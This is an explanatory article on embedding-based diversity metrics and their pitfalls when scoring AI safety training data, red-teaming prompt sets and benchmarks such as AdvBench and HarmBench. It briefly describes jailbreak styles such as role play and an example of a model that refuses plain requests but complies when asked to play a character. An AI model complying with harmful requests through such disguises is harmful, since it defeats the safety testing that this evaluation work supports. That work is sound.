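# Can embedding-space diversity metrics be trusted for alignment and evaluation datasets?

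## What do these metrics measure, and why are they used on safety data?

An embedding-space diversity metric measures how varied a collection of texts is. A model turns each text into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and a formula combines the vectors into a single score. Developers use these scores on datasets for making language models safe, or for testing whether they are safe, partly because nobody has to read or label the texts. They usually take a high score as a sign that a model will learn more than one lesson from the training set, or that the test covers more than one kind of attack.

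### From texts to one number

A text's embedding is the vector that a model assigns to it. Every embedding from a given model has the same length, regardless of how long the text is. Gemini embedding models produce 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google's *Embeddings* documentation, while MiniLM, a small open model that appears throughout this literature, produces 384. Training moves texts of similar meaning toward one another, so the information lies in an embedding's position, and any single number means little by itself.

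The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unrelated sentences tend to score near 0, not near −1. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the Sentence Transformers software library, which computes embeddings, gives an example from MiniLM in which "The new movie is awesome" has a similarity of 0.89 with "The new movie is so great" and −0.05 with "A woman watches TV".

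Another example there has three sentences: one calls the weather lovely, one mentions the sun outside, and one says that a man drove to the stadium. The two weather sentences have a similarity of 0.666, and the stadium sentence has similarities of 0.105 and 0.141 with them. The three similarities average 0.304, so the set's mean pairwise distance, which is one minus that average, is 0.696. Without the stadium sentence it would be 0.334, so adding one unrelated text roughly doubles this measure of diversity.

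A set of 520 prompts has 134,940 pairs, and averaging over all of them gives one number. Other scores summarize the same vectors differently. The Vendi score, for instance, converts the whole table of similarities into an effective number of distinct texts.

### The datasets and the decisions

Some safety data is used to train models. Refusal data pairs harmful requests with the refusals a developer wants the model to learn. Preference data gives two responses to each prompt and marks the better one. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, runs its experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries. Each entry has a prompt, two responses, a mark for the more helpful response and a yes-or-no safety label for each response. One dataset can serve as both refusal and preference data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes SafeEdit as having 4,050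 training items across nine kinds of unsafe content, with a safe response and an unsafe one for each malicious query.

A diversity score is supposed to help a developer choose among candidate training sets, but the score depends on whether the prompts or the responses go into the embedding model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares four refusal datasets that share the same harmful prompts. The narrowest uses one fixed refusal sentence for every prompt. The next picks at random from ten stock refusals, another uses a model's own safe answers, and the most varied has those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical. A score on the prompts alone would be identical for all four. This matters in practice because *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that many refusals in public safety datasets follow the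 same few templates, no matter how varied the requests are.

Red-teaming sets collect prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Some are plain requests, while others, known as jailbreaks, disguise the request. Jailbreaks can be much longer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), 400 plain requests from HarmBench average 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak average 142. Diversity metrics are used on these sets to judge whether the testing was broad enough, or whether an automated attacker kept producing similar prompts.

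Safety researchers use embedding scores to measure the diversity of attack prompts. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source framework with 37 attack methods, computes the mean pairwise distance among each method's successful prompts and treats a higher value as a sign of broader coverage of a model's vulnerabilities. *AutoRed* (2025), a method for generating attack prompts, reports one minus the average cosine similarity over pairs that can be either two generated instructions or a seed text and an instruction. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports the average similarity of successful attacks and includes similarity in the attacker's training reward.

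*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses the score to decide whether an attacker model has narrowed, under a formal rule set before training began. An attacker counts as narrowed if the average distance among its attacks on the same harmful request falls below 75% of the untrained attacker's figure, the whole 95% confidence interval is below that threshold, and the attacks still succeed. All three training runs met the rule at the last check, with ratios between 0.61 and 0.63. The rule compares each attacker with its own untrained version under the same embedding model, which requires much less of the metric than OpenRT's interpretation does.

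Benchmarks are fixed test sets that developers use to compare models, and many of them began as red-teaming material. For HarmBench, GPT-4 distilled the use policies of major AI companies into guidelines, and researchers then wrote harmful requests by hand. If a benchmark contains many similar prompts, it counts the same weakness or strength many times. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked for this by comparing every pair of prompts within HarmBench and within AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt in its set was below a chosen threshold. Since no threshold is generally accepted, they ran the same test on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

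At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics sample. HarmBench did better, with 16% duplicates against 3.5%. This threshold may count prompts as duplicates when they only share a subject, so the 11% figure may understate how much of AdvBench is unique. But more than 45% of AdvBench still counted as duplicated at 0.95, where a shared subject is a much less likely explanation.

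### Three things that people call diversity

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on language technology with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. It found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and researchers seldom explained why they wanted diversity. This matters because different purposes call for different measures. On safety data, "diversity" refers to at least three separate properties.

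Embedding scores directly measure spread, meaning how far apart the vectors lie or how many directions they occupy. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies mean pairwise distance as the most common of these scores. It requires only vectors, not labels, so a developer can compute it for any set of texts without first defining categories.

An older tradition starts by sorting items into categories. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, argued that fields as different as ecology and energy policy use "diversity" to mean some mixture of the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items fill them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. An ecological community of twenty beetle species has more variety than one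 with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, but Stirling judges the beetle community less diverse because it lacks disparity.

The same terms apply reasonably well to safety data. A training set with nine kinds of unsafe content has more variety than a set with four. MiJaBench, the benchmark in *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), balances its 43,961 adversarial prompts across demographic groups, with between 1,996 and 2,000 per group in each language, so that no group dominates the overall safety score. A set that covers election falsehoods, self-harm and malicious code has more disparity than a set that covers three types of fraud.

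Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, because the weights are a matter of judgment. An electricity supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three more similar ones. A formula can't determine how similar the sources in the even mix would have to be to reverse that ranking. A developer who reports a single embedding score has accepted some such weighting, usually without choosing it.

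Coverage is the share of a space of possible cases that a dataset reaches, so someone has to specify that space first. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 14 risk categories, such as privacy or violent crimes, and 11 attack styles, such as role play or slang. Coverage is then the fraction of the 154 cells that contain at least one attack.

Often no such list exists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover, which leaves no total to measure their coverage against. Coverage also depends on which list is used. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes three senses of "AI safety" data: harmful content, jailbreaks, and harmful conduct by models that can use tools. One carefully made dataset, on fraud and leaks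 of personal data, had zero coverage of the six harm categories that the study tracked because its subject fell outside them, not because the dataset was poor.

Clustering embeddings can produce a list of the harms that a set of benchmarks covers. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) embedded prompts from five safety benchmarks, grouped the vectors into six clusters and had a language model name the harms. The benchmarks had different emphases, with one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. This method is useful for seeing what one benchmark has and another lacks. But a harm that all five benchmarks omit produces no vectors, so it forms no cluster and does not show up as a gap.

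### A wide spread that misses a whole kind of failure

Suppose a developer uses Wang and colleagues' grid to write 14 plain requests, one for each risk category. The topics range from defamation to weapons, so embeddings that reflect topic will lie far apart. If every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the mean pairwise distance is 0.9, which would suggest a very diverse set. Yet the set fills only 14 of the 154 cells, or 9%, and contains no role play, false claims of authority or hypothetical scenarios. A model that refuses every plain request but complies when asked to play a character would pass this test.

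Now suppose the developer writes all 154 prompts, one per cell. Prompts on the same topic resemble each other, say with a similarity of 0.6, and prompts on different topics stay at 0.1. Of the 11,781 pairs, 770 share a topic. The average similarity is therefore 0.133 and the mean pairwise distance is 0.867, so the set with complete coverage scores lower than the set with 9% coverage.

The similarities in this example are invented, and an embedding model that responded strongly to attack style could shrink the difference or reverse it. But the formula allows the example's result. Adding more prompts of the same sort would not help either, because a hundred plain requests per category would give the developer 1,400 prompts and still only 14 cells.

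### How a score can mislead

One problem is that different formulas can give substantially different scores to the same data, as Su and colleagues note of the 21 embedding-based measures they collected. For the three sentences about the weather and the stadium, the average distance is 0.696, the largest is 0.895 and the smallest is 0.334, and all three quantities are used as diversity measures. Measures with the same name can also differ. "Remote-Clique" means the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

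The sample can also distort a score. A text in a larger set is more likely to have a close match, so Golchin and Wetter cut the mathematics problems down to the size of each safety set before comparing them. Sample size also varies, less visibly, when researchers score only part of their data. *OpenRT* scores only successful prompts, so the diversity score for an attack method that rarely works is based on a small and unusual subset of the prompts it tried.

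The score also depends on the embedding model. Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart* runs the same three sentences through a different type of model, whose vectors have 30,522 entries, nearly all of them zero. Its figures, when converted to cosines, give a mean pairwise distance of about 0.90, compared with 0.70 for MiniLM. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which uses the Vendi score on generated text, warns that the score's absolute value depends on the embedding model and the similarity function, and therefore compares systems only under the same embedding model.

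Even if a developer gets all of this right, distance in the vector space may not match the differences that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues object to embedding scores because prompts that lie far apart are not necessarily different attacks. Requests on unrelated topics may succeed through the same weakness in the model, and the model may refuse one request but fully answer another that differs by only a few words.

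## How is each score computed, and why can two scores disagree?

All of these scores are computed from the same vectors, but they can disagree because each formula uses a different part of the information in them.

Average cosine similarity can be nearly the same for two sets of texts that few people would call equally varied. In an invented example with 100 texts per set, set A consists of two unrelated prompts, each copied 50 times, so the similarity is 1 between copies of the same prompt and 0 between different prompts. Set B consists of 100 different prompts, and any two have a similarity of exactly 0.5. The average similarity is about 0.5 in both sets.

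In the formulas below, n is the number of texts and cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of texts i and j. Each embedding is first rescaled to length 1, so cᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two embeddings and every text has a similarity of 1 to itself.

### Mean pairwise distance

A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula is:

mean pairwise distance = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i < j

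Set A has 4,950 pairs. The 2,450 pairs within a group have a similarity of 1, and the other 2,500 have a similarity of 0. The average similarity is therefore 0.495, and the mean pairwise distance is 0.505. The mean pairwise distance for set B is 0.500. By this measure, set A, with two distinct prompts, is very slightly more diverse than set B, with a hundred.

Ecologists have long used a measure nearly identical to mean pairwise distance, called Rao's quadratic entropy. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of diversity measures, describes it as the average dissimilarity between two individuals drawn at random from a community. A random draw can pick the same individual twice, so Rao's version also includes the n pairs that match a text with itself, all at distance 0. It equals the mean pairwise distance times (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.500 for set A and 0.495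 for set B. The difference between the two measures is negligible in a set of thousands.

Rao's version has a useful identity, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a reanalysis of claims that language models all write alike, sets out in an appendix:

Rao's quadratic entropy = 1 − (length of the average embedding)² = total variance of the embeddings

A program can therefore compute the score by adding up the vectors once, without comparing any pairs. The identity also implies that two sets get the same score whenever their average embeddings have the same length, even if the texts in one set form two tight clumps and the texts in the other are spread evenly.

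Implementations of Rao's entropy can give scores that differ by a factor of two. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) measures dissimilarity by squared straight-line distance and finds that Rao's entropy is twice the variance. Between vectors of length 1, squared distance is exactly double the cosine distance, so halving a score based on squared distance gives the score based on cosine distance.

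Rao's entropy also becomes less sensitive as a set grows more varied. If a set consists of m equal-sized groups of identical texts, and the embeddings of different groups are at right angles, its Rao's entropy is 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

Rao's entropy is still worth keeping because it can be split by source. When several sources contribute equal numbers of texts, the entropy of the pooled set is exactly the average within-source entropy plus the variance between the sources' average embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* illustrates this with two forests of 50 species. Every plot in the first forest contains all the species, while each plot in the second contains a single species that differs from plot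 to plot. The pooled score is the same for both. Similarly, the pooled score for a red-teaming set built by several automated attackers may not show whether each attacker is varied or each repeats itself in its own way, but splitting the score does.

### The spectrum and the Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, object to average similarity partly because it flattens out in this way. Their alternative takes five steps:

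1. Fill an n by n similarity matrix with the values cᵢⱼ.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These are the spectrum, and they are never negative and sum to 1.
4. Compute their Shannon entropy, H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, counting 0 log 0 as 0.
5. Raise e to the power H.

Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction is the one with the largest possible share. If all the embeddings point the same way, there is one eigenvalue of 1 and the Vendi score is 1. If all n embeddings are perpendicular to one another, there are n eigenvalues of 1/n and the score is n.

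In set A the embeddings are spread equally across two directions. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and 98 zeros, so the entropy is log 2 and the Vendi score is 2.

All the texts in Set B share one direction, because any two of them have something in common. Its eigenvalue is (1 + 99 × 0.5)/100 = 0.505. The remaining 0.495 is split evenly among 99 other directions, at 0.005 each. Most of the entropy comes from these 99 small eigenvalues, which contribute 2.623, while the large one contributes 0.345. The total is 2.968, so the Vendi score is exp(2.968) = 19.45.

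Friedman and Dieng interpret the Vendi score as an effective number, meaning that a sample with a score of m is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. Doubling the number of equal-sized, unrelated groups doubles the score, which gives ratios a meaning they lack for mean distance. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, show why this interpretation works for sets like A by proving that when texts are identical within each group and orthogonal (at right angles) between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares of the set. The Vendi score then equals the exponential entropy an ecologist would compute from species counts, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the species.

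Real texts do not satisfy those conditions, which makes the effective number harder to interpret. Set B's score does not mean that it contains 19 or 20 distinct kinds of prompt. Similarly, the three sentences about the weather and the stadium from the previous section have eigenvalues of about 0.570, 0.319 and 0.111, which give a Vendi score of 2.53. Most readers would probably count two subjects, and the extra 0.53 comes from the differences between the two weather sentences.

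The calculation can take much less computation than the five steps suggest. Suppose the rescaled embeddings form a matrix with n rows, one per text, and d columns, one per entry of the vectors. The squares of this matrix's singular values, divided by n, are the nonzero eigenvalues of the spectrum. A program can therefore get the exact result from a d by d matrix instead of an n by n one. For 10,000 texts and MiniLM's 384-entry vectors, the matrix has about 147,000 entries instead of 100 million.

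Friedman and Dieng also object that average similarity does not account for correlations between features, which matters for attack data. Suppose half of a 100-prompt set consists of plain requests about fraud and the other half of role-play about weapons. If a match in topic or style each adds 0.5 to similarity, this set has the same similarity matrix as set A. If the set instead has 25 prompts for each combination of topic and style, the mean pairwise distance is still 0.505, because more pairs match halfway and fewer match completely or not at all. The Vendi score rises from 2 to 2.83 because topic and style now vary independently. A developer who compared the two versions by mean distance would see no benefit from trying each style on each topic.

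### Squared eigenvalues, effective rank and centring

The RKE score uses the same spectrum but squares the eigenvalues instead of taking their entropy:

RKE score = 1 / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / (average of cᵢⱼ² over all n² entries of the similarity matrix)

The second form doesn't require eigenvalues and is easy to compare with mean distance. Mean distance depends on the average similarity, while the RKE score depends on the average squared similarity. In set A, half of the entries are 1 and half are 0, so squaring leaves the average at 0.5, and the score is 2. In set B, squaring lowers 9,900 entries from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the 100 self-similarities at 1, so the average is 0.2575 and the score is 3.88. Summing the squared eigenvalues of set B also gives 0.2575, because 0.505² is 0.2550 and the 99 small squares add 0.0025.

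Squaring also removes the sign of the similarity. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions have a mean pairwise distance of 2, the largest possible, but their RKE and Vendi scores are both 1, the same as for two duplicates. Sentence embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, so this usually matters little unless you subtract the average vector first.

Jalali, Li and Farnia proposed the score in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Generative Models in Learning Multi-modal Distributions* as a way to count the modes, or separate clumps, in a generative model's output. Their proofs assume a Gaussian similarity function, which falls to almost zero as two points move apart, and clumps that are narrow relative to the function's width. Cosine similarity has no such width to adjust, and two prompts about different crimes may well keep a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4, so the proofs do not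 guarantee that the score counts modes when it is computed with cosine similarity. Papers also report the score on different scales. Jalali and colleagues define it as a logarithm, as does the catalogue of formulas by Su and colleagues, whereas *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) takes the exponential. Set B scores 1.36 on the logarithmic scale and 3.88 after taking the exponential.

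The participation ratio, common in neuroscience, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For uncentred, rescaled embeddings, the eigenvalues sum to 1, so the participation ratio equals the RKE score. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of a matrix's rank, which is the number of directions with a nonzero share. With five equal eigenvalues it is 5, and if one of them shrinks it falls to between 4 and 5. Some papers report it as a fraction of the matrix's size. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.18 for the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain and 0.5 for random wiring.

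The term "effective rank" is less settled. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value of a matrix by the sum of the singular values, take the Shannon entropy of these shares and raise e to that power. The result depends on the matrix used. For the similarity matrix, the singular values are its eigenvalues, so the effective rank is the Vendi score, as Friedman and Dieng point out. For the embedding matrix, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots reduces the ratios between large and small values, which makes the shares more even. Set A still scores 2, but set B rises from 19.45 to about 88. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) lists both versions as legitimate extensions of effective rank, so readers can't interpret a reported effective rank without knowing which matrix was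 used.

Centring causes an even larger change. Many analysis tools subtract the average embedding from every vector before they compute a spectrum. In set A, this leaves two clumps on a single line, on opposite sides of the origin, so effective rank and participation ratio both fall to 1. In set B, it removes the shared direction and leaves 99 equal ones, so both scores rise to 99. They would still be 99 if every pair in set B had a similarity of 0.99, even though the texts would then be near-copies, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.01 and an uncentred Vendi score of 1.11. This is because, after centring, both scores reflect the number of directions in the remaining variation, however small that variation is.

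This happened in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which collected 50 responses from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics. On the topic of time, 80.5% of the pooled responses compared time to a river. Rao's entropy within a single model's responses averaged 0.144, the lowest of the 12 topics. On centred embeddings, however, participation ratio ranked time as the most diverse topic and effective rank placed it second, because the small differences among the river metaphors pointed in many directions. When a language model labelled the idea in 100 responses per topic, time was the second most concentrated topic, which supports the low ranking from Rao's entropy. The paper therefore does not use the two centred scores to rank topics.

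### Volumes, clusters and other summaries

The log-determinant score measures the volume that the embeddings span. Its formula is log det(K + εI), where K is the similarity matrix before division by n, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. Without ε, a single zero eigenvalue would make the score minus infinity, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Su and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶.

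The log-determinant is almost exactly 0 for a set of texts whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, and below 0 for any less varied set. Set B scores −64.7. Set A scores −1,346 because it has 98 zero eigenvalues, each of which contributes log(10⁻⁶). With ε at 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶, it would score −669, so its score depends mostly on the developer's choice of ε. Replacing one of 100 texts at right angles with a copy of another lowers the log-determinant from 0 to −13.1, but lowers the Vendi score only from 100 to 98.6. This sensitivity might help a developer detect exact copies, but it makes the log-determinant a poor summary of anything else. Zero eigenvalues are also unavoidable once a set has more texts than its embeddings have dimensions.

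Entropy over clusters is closer to the older practice of sorting items into categories. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the embeddings into K groups and tries to minimise their squared distances to the group centres. If f₁, …, f_K are the shares of texts in the groups, the score is −Σ fⱼ log fⱼ, sometimes divided by log K to keep it between 0 and 1. Another version in Su and colleagues' catalogue reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and counts the texts in each grid square.

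With K = 2, set A splits into its two groups and the entropy is log 2, or an effective number of 2. Set B has no groups. Its texts are all equally far apart, so every division into two groups has the same total squared distance to the centres, and the algorithm keeps whichever division it randomly starts with. An even split gives an effective number of 2, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 1.06. Real data is rarely this extreme, but the score can never exceed log K, so with K = 10, a set with 40 kinds of attack will look the same as a set with 10. Once texts are assigned to groups, the distances between groups also don't affect the score, so ten kinds of fraud can score as high as ten unrelated harms.

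Graph entropy treats the texts as points joined by lines whose weights are the cosine distances. For each text, the distances to all the others get divided by their sum, so that they act like probabilities, and their Shannon entropy measures how even they are. The score is the total over all texts:

graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ log fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ is the distance from text i to text j divided by the sum of all distances from text i

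In set A, each text has 50 others at distance 1 and the rest at distance 0, so its entropy is log 50 and the total over all texts is 391. In set B, each text has 99 others, all at the same distance, so its entropy is log 99 and the total is 460. The totals grow with the number of texts, so comparing them only makes sense for sets of equal size.

Estève and colleagues classify graph entropy as a measure of disparity because it combines distances. But dividing by the sum removes their scale. If every distance in set B shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the graph entropy would still be 460, the maximum for 100 texts. The formula measures how evenly the distances are distributed, not how large they are. Graph entropy performed best overall in Su and colleagues' benchmark, so evenness evidently tracks something useful in the data they built. A developer who wants to rule out a set of near-copies also needs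 a metric that reflects the size of the distances.

DCScore, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treats each text as its own class and asks how confidently a classifier could tell it from the others. For text i, the probability of a correct answer is

pᵢ = exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ)

and the score is the sum of these probabilities. If the texts are hard to tell apart, each pᵢ is near 1/n and the sum is near 1. If they are easy to tell apart, the sum approaches n. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how large a difference in similarity has to be before it counts.

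The temperature τ can greatly change how DCScore compares two sets. With cosine similarity and τ = 1, set A scores 1.46 and set B scores 1.64, so they look about equally repetitive. With τ = 0.1, they score 2.0 and 60. At τ = 1, even a hundred texts whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other score only 2.7, so DCScore can sensibly be read as an effective number only when the temperature is low.

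### The order of the score and rare failures

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi score to a family, with a number q, the order, that sets how much small eigenvalues count:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), over the nonzero eigenvalues

At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches the ordinary Vendi score as q approaches 1. Order 2 gives the RKE score, order 0 gives the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and infinite order gives 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For any set, the score never increases as q rises. Ecologists use the same scheme for species counts and call the results Hill numbers.

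The choice of order matters for safety data because the failures a developer most wants to find may be rare in the set. A set of 200 attack prompts might contain 20 identical copies of each of ten kinds, with a similarity of 0 between prompts of different kinds. Every order gives this set a score of 10. The developer could then add two copies of an eleventh kind, which also has a similarity of 0 to the rest, or keep the ten kinds and replace the copies within each kind with rewordings whose similarity to one another is 0.8.

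| Order q | Set A | Set B | Ten kinds, copied | With a rare eleventh kind | Ten kinds, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 11 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 59.5 | 10 | 10.54 | 78.4 |
| 1 (Vendi score) | 2 | 19.45 | 10 | 10.33 | 28.5 |
| 2 (RKE score) | 2 | 3.88 | 10 | 10.19 | 15.2 |
| Infinite | 2 | 1.98 | 10 | 10.10 | 12.3 |

The new kind of attack barely affects a score of order 2, because its 1% share becomes 0.01% when squared. Lower orders give the new attack more weight, but they increase the weight of rewordings even more. Rewording adds about 27 times as much to the score as the new attack does at order 2, about 55 times as much at order 1, and about 127 times as much at order 0.5. The formula treats the many small eigenvalues that rewording creates the same way as the small eigenvalue of a rare attack.

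Whether rewording counts as noise depends on the dataset's purpose. A training set meant to make refusals robust to phrasing may need varied wording. But for a red-teaming set meant to find new kinds of failure, a Vendi score of 28.5 would be badly misleading, because the set still contains only ten kinds of failure.

Pasarkar and Dieng found the same problem in a simulation of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, that takes one of its shapes in only about 1% of samples. They scored 20,000 samples that included the rare shape and 20,000 that did not. The scores differed substantially at orders 0.5 and 1 but hardly at all at the lowest and highest orders. Their explanation is that a very low order detects rare classes only when there is little variation within the common ones. For generated images, they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect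 duplication. They also say that the right order depends on the similarity function, so their recommendation for images is weak evidence for which order to use with embeddings of jailbreaks.

No order q can be used to detect that a rare attack is missing. Tuning q until a known rare attack shows up in the score would not help much, because the next one may be rarer or closer to the common prompts. Reporting scores at two orders is more useful. If the Vendi and RKE scores are close, as in set A, a few directions of similar size account for the result. If the Vendi score is several times larger, as in set B, most of it comes from small eigenvalues, and someone has to read a sample of the prompts to see whether those eigenvalues reflect rare attacks or different wordings of the same ones.

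## How do sample size and embedding dimension change the score?

A developer can score a finished collection of texts or the source that produces them. AdvBench is a finished collection of 520 requests, so its Vendi score is exact once the developer has chosen an embedding model and a formula. An automated attacker can keep writing prompts indefinitely, so 520 of its prompts are only a sample. The sample's score estimates the score of an unlimited supply, and for most formulas the estimate is too low on average. Statisticians call this average error estimator bias.

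The score of a finished collection has no estimator bias, but it still depends on the collection's size. If one developer draws 100 prompts from a pool and another draws 5,000 from the same pool, the larger set will usually have higher Vendi and RKE scores. The higher scores are accurate, since the larger set covers more directions in embedding space, but they aren't evidence that the second developer chose more varied prompts.

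### Why small samples score low

The bias arises because entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. The d by d matrix from the previous section, which gives the same Vendi score as the similarity matrix, is an average over the texts. Each text contributes the products of every pair of entries in its embedding. Because the matrix is an average, it is unbiased, and over many samples it averages out to the matrix of the whole distribution. The expected entropy of a sample therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the distribution.

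In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) use the same two facts to prove that the expected log of the Vendi score never falls as n grows. If one text is deleted at random from a set of n + 1, the matrices of the n + 1 possible smaller sets average to the full set's matrix, so the full set's entropy is at least the average of theirs. This inequality holds wherever the texts came from, so it also applies to finished datasets. Adding a particular text can still lower the score. For example, if 100 texts have embeddings at right angles to each other, adding a copy of one lowers the Vendi score from 100 to 99.6.

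Sampling lowers entropy by making the eigenvalues more uneven than the true ones. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) reviews a classic result by Marchenko and Pastur for data with the same true variance in every direction. If r, the dimension divided by the sample size, is below 1, the sample eigenvalues spread out between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)² times the true value. For 520 texts and 384 dimensions, that range is 0.02 to 3.46 times the true value, so some directions look nearly empty and others look dominant even though all have equal variance.

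### A worked case

The size of the bias is easiest to calculate for the RKE score, which is 1 divided by the average squared similarity. Of the n² entries in the similarity matrix, n compare a text with itself and equal 1. The other entries average 1/R, where R is the RKE score of the whole distribution. So, on average over samples,

1 / (sample RKE) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 1/R

Suppose the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. The squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/d, so R = d and

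sample RKE ≈ nd / (n + d − 1)

With 520 texts, the expected score is about 221 for MiniLM, which has 384 dimensions, and about 445 for a Gemini embedding with 3,072. The true value in each case equals the number of dimensions. At 768 dimensions, a common size for embedding models, 100 texts score about 89 and 5,000 texts score about 666. Two developers who sampled the same source at those two sizes would report diversity scores that differ more than sevenfold.

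Physicists use nearly the same formula as a benchmark for data without structure. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Diagnostics of Higher-Order Structural Reorganization in Finite Statistical Systems*, simulate magnets with N sites, collect M configurations and compare the participation ratio with MN/(M + N). The ratio stays below this value even for hot, disordered magnets, which the researchers attribute to remaining correlations between the sites. For text, an RKE score close to nd/(n + d − 1) means the sample is too small to distinguish the source from random directions, and a score far below it means the texts share a lot of structure.

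A result from quantum physics gives the Vendi score for the same case. In *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, Page studied the eigenvalues of random quantum states, which closely match the spectrum here when the dimensions are large. The expected log of the Vendi score is about log m − m/(2M), where m is the smaller of n and d, and M is the larger. For 520 texts, that gives a score of about 265 in 384 dimensions and 478 in 3,072 dimensions. In *Average Rényi Entropy of a Subsystem in Random Pure State*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) extend the formula to other orders. They find that when n is much larger than d, the gap between log d and the expected log score grows in proportion to the order, so on evenly spread data the RKE score has about twice the bias of the Vendi score on a log scale.

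### Concentrated data

Text embeddings are much less evenly spread, so a small sample lowers their RKE score much less. If the true score is 15, a sample of 520 texts has an expected score of 14.6, whether the vectors have 384 entries or 3,072. This is because adding 1/n, here 1/520, barely changes 1/15, while it would nearly double 1/384.

The Vendi score depends more on small eigenvalues, which a sample may still estimate badly. The table compares the uniform case with an invented source. In the invented source, half of every embedding's squared length lies along one shared direction, and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. Pairs of texts from this source have an average similarity of 0.5, as in set B of the previous section.

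| Source | Dimensions | True RKE | RKE from 520 texts | True Vendi | Vendi from 520 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 384 | 384 | 221 | 384 | 265 |
| Uniform | 3,072 | 3,072 | 445 | 3,072 | 478 |
| Half shared | 384 | 3.99 | 3.97 | 39.1 | 32.6 |
| Half shared | 3,072 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 110.8 | 43.7 |

For the source with a shared direction, the RKE score is almost exact, while the Vendi score in 3,072 dimensions is 60% too low. Real spectra usually fall off gradually, so they should lie between these extremes. When a few hundred texts give a small RKE score and a large Vendi score, the RKE score is the more reliable estimate of the source, although it contains less information about rare kinds of text.

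### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, prove that the Vendi score with cosine similarity approaches its true value once the number of samples, n, is on the order of the embedding dimension, d. They also prove an error bound for the RKE score that shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend on d.

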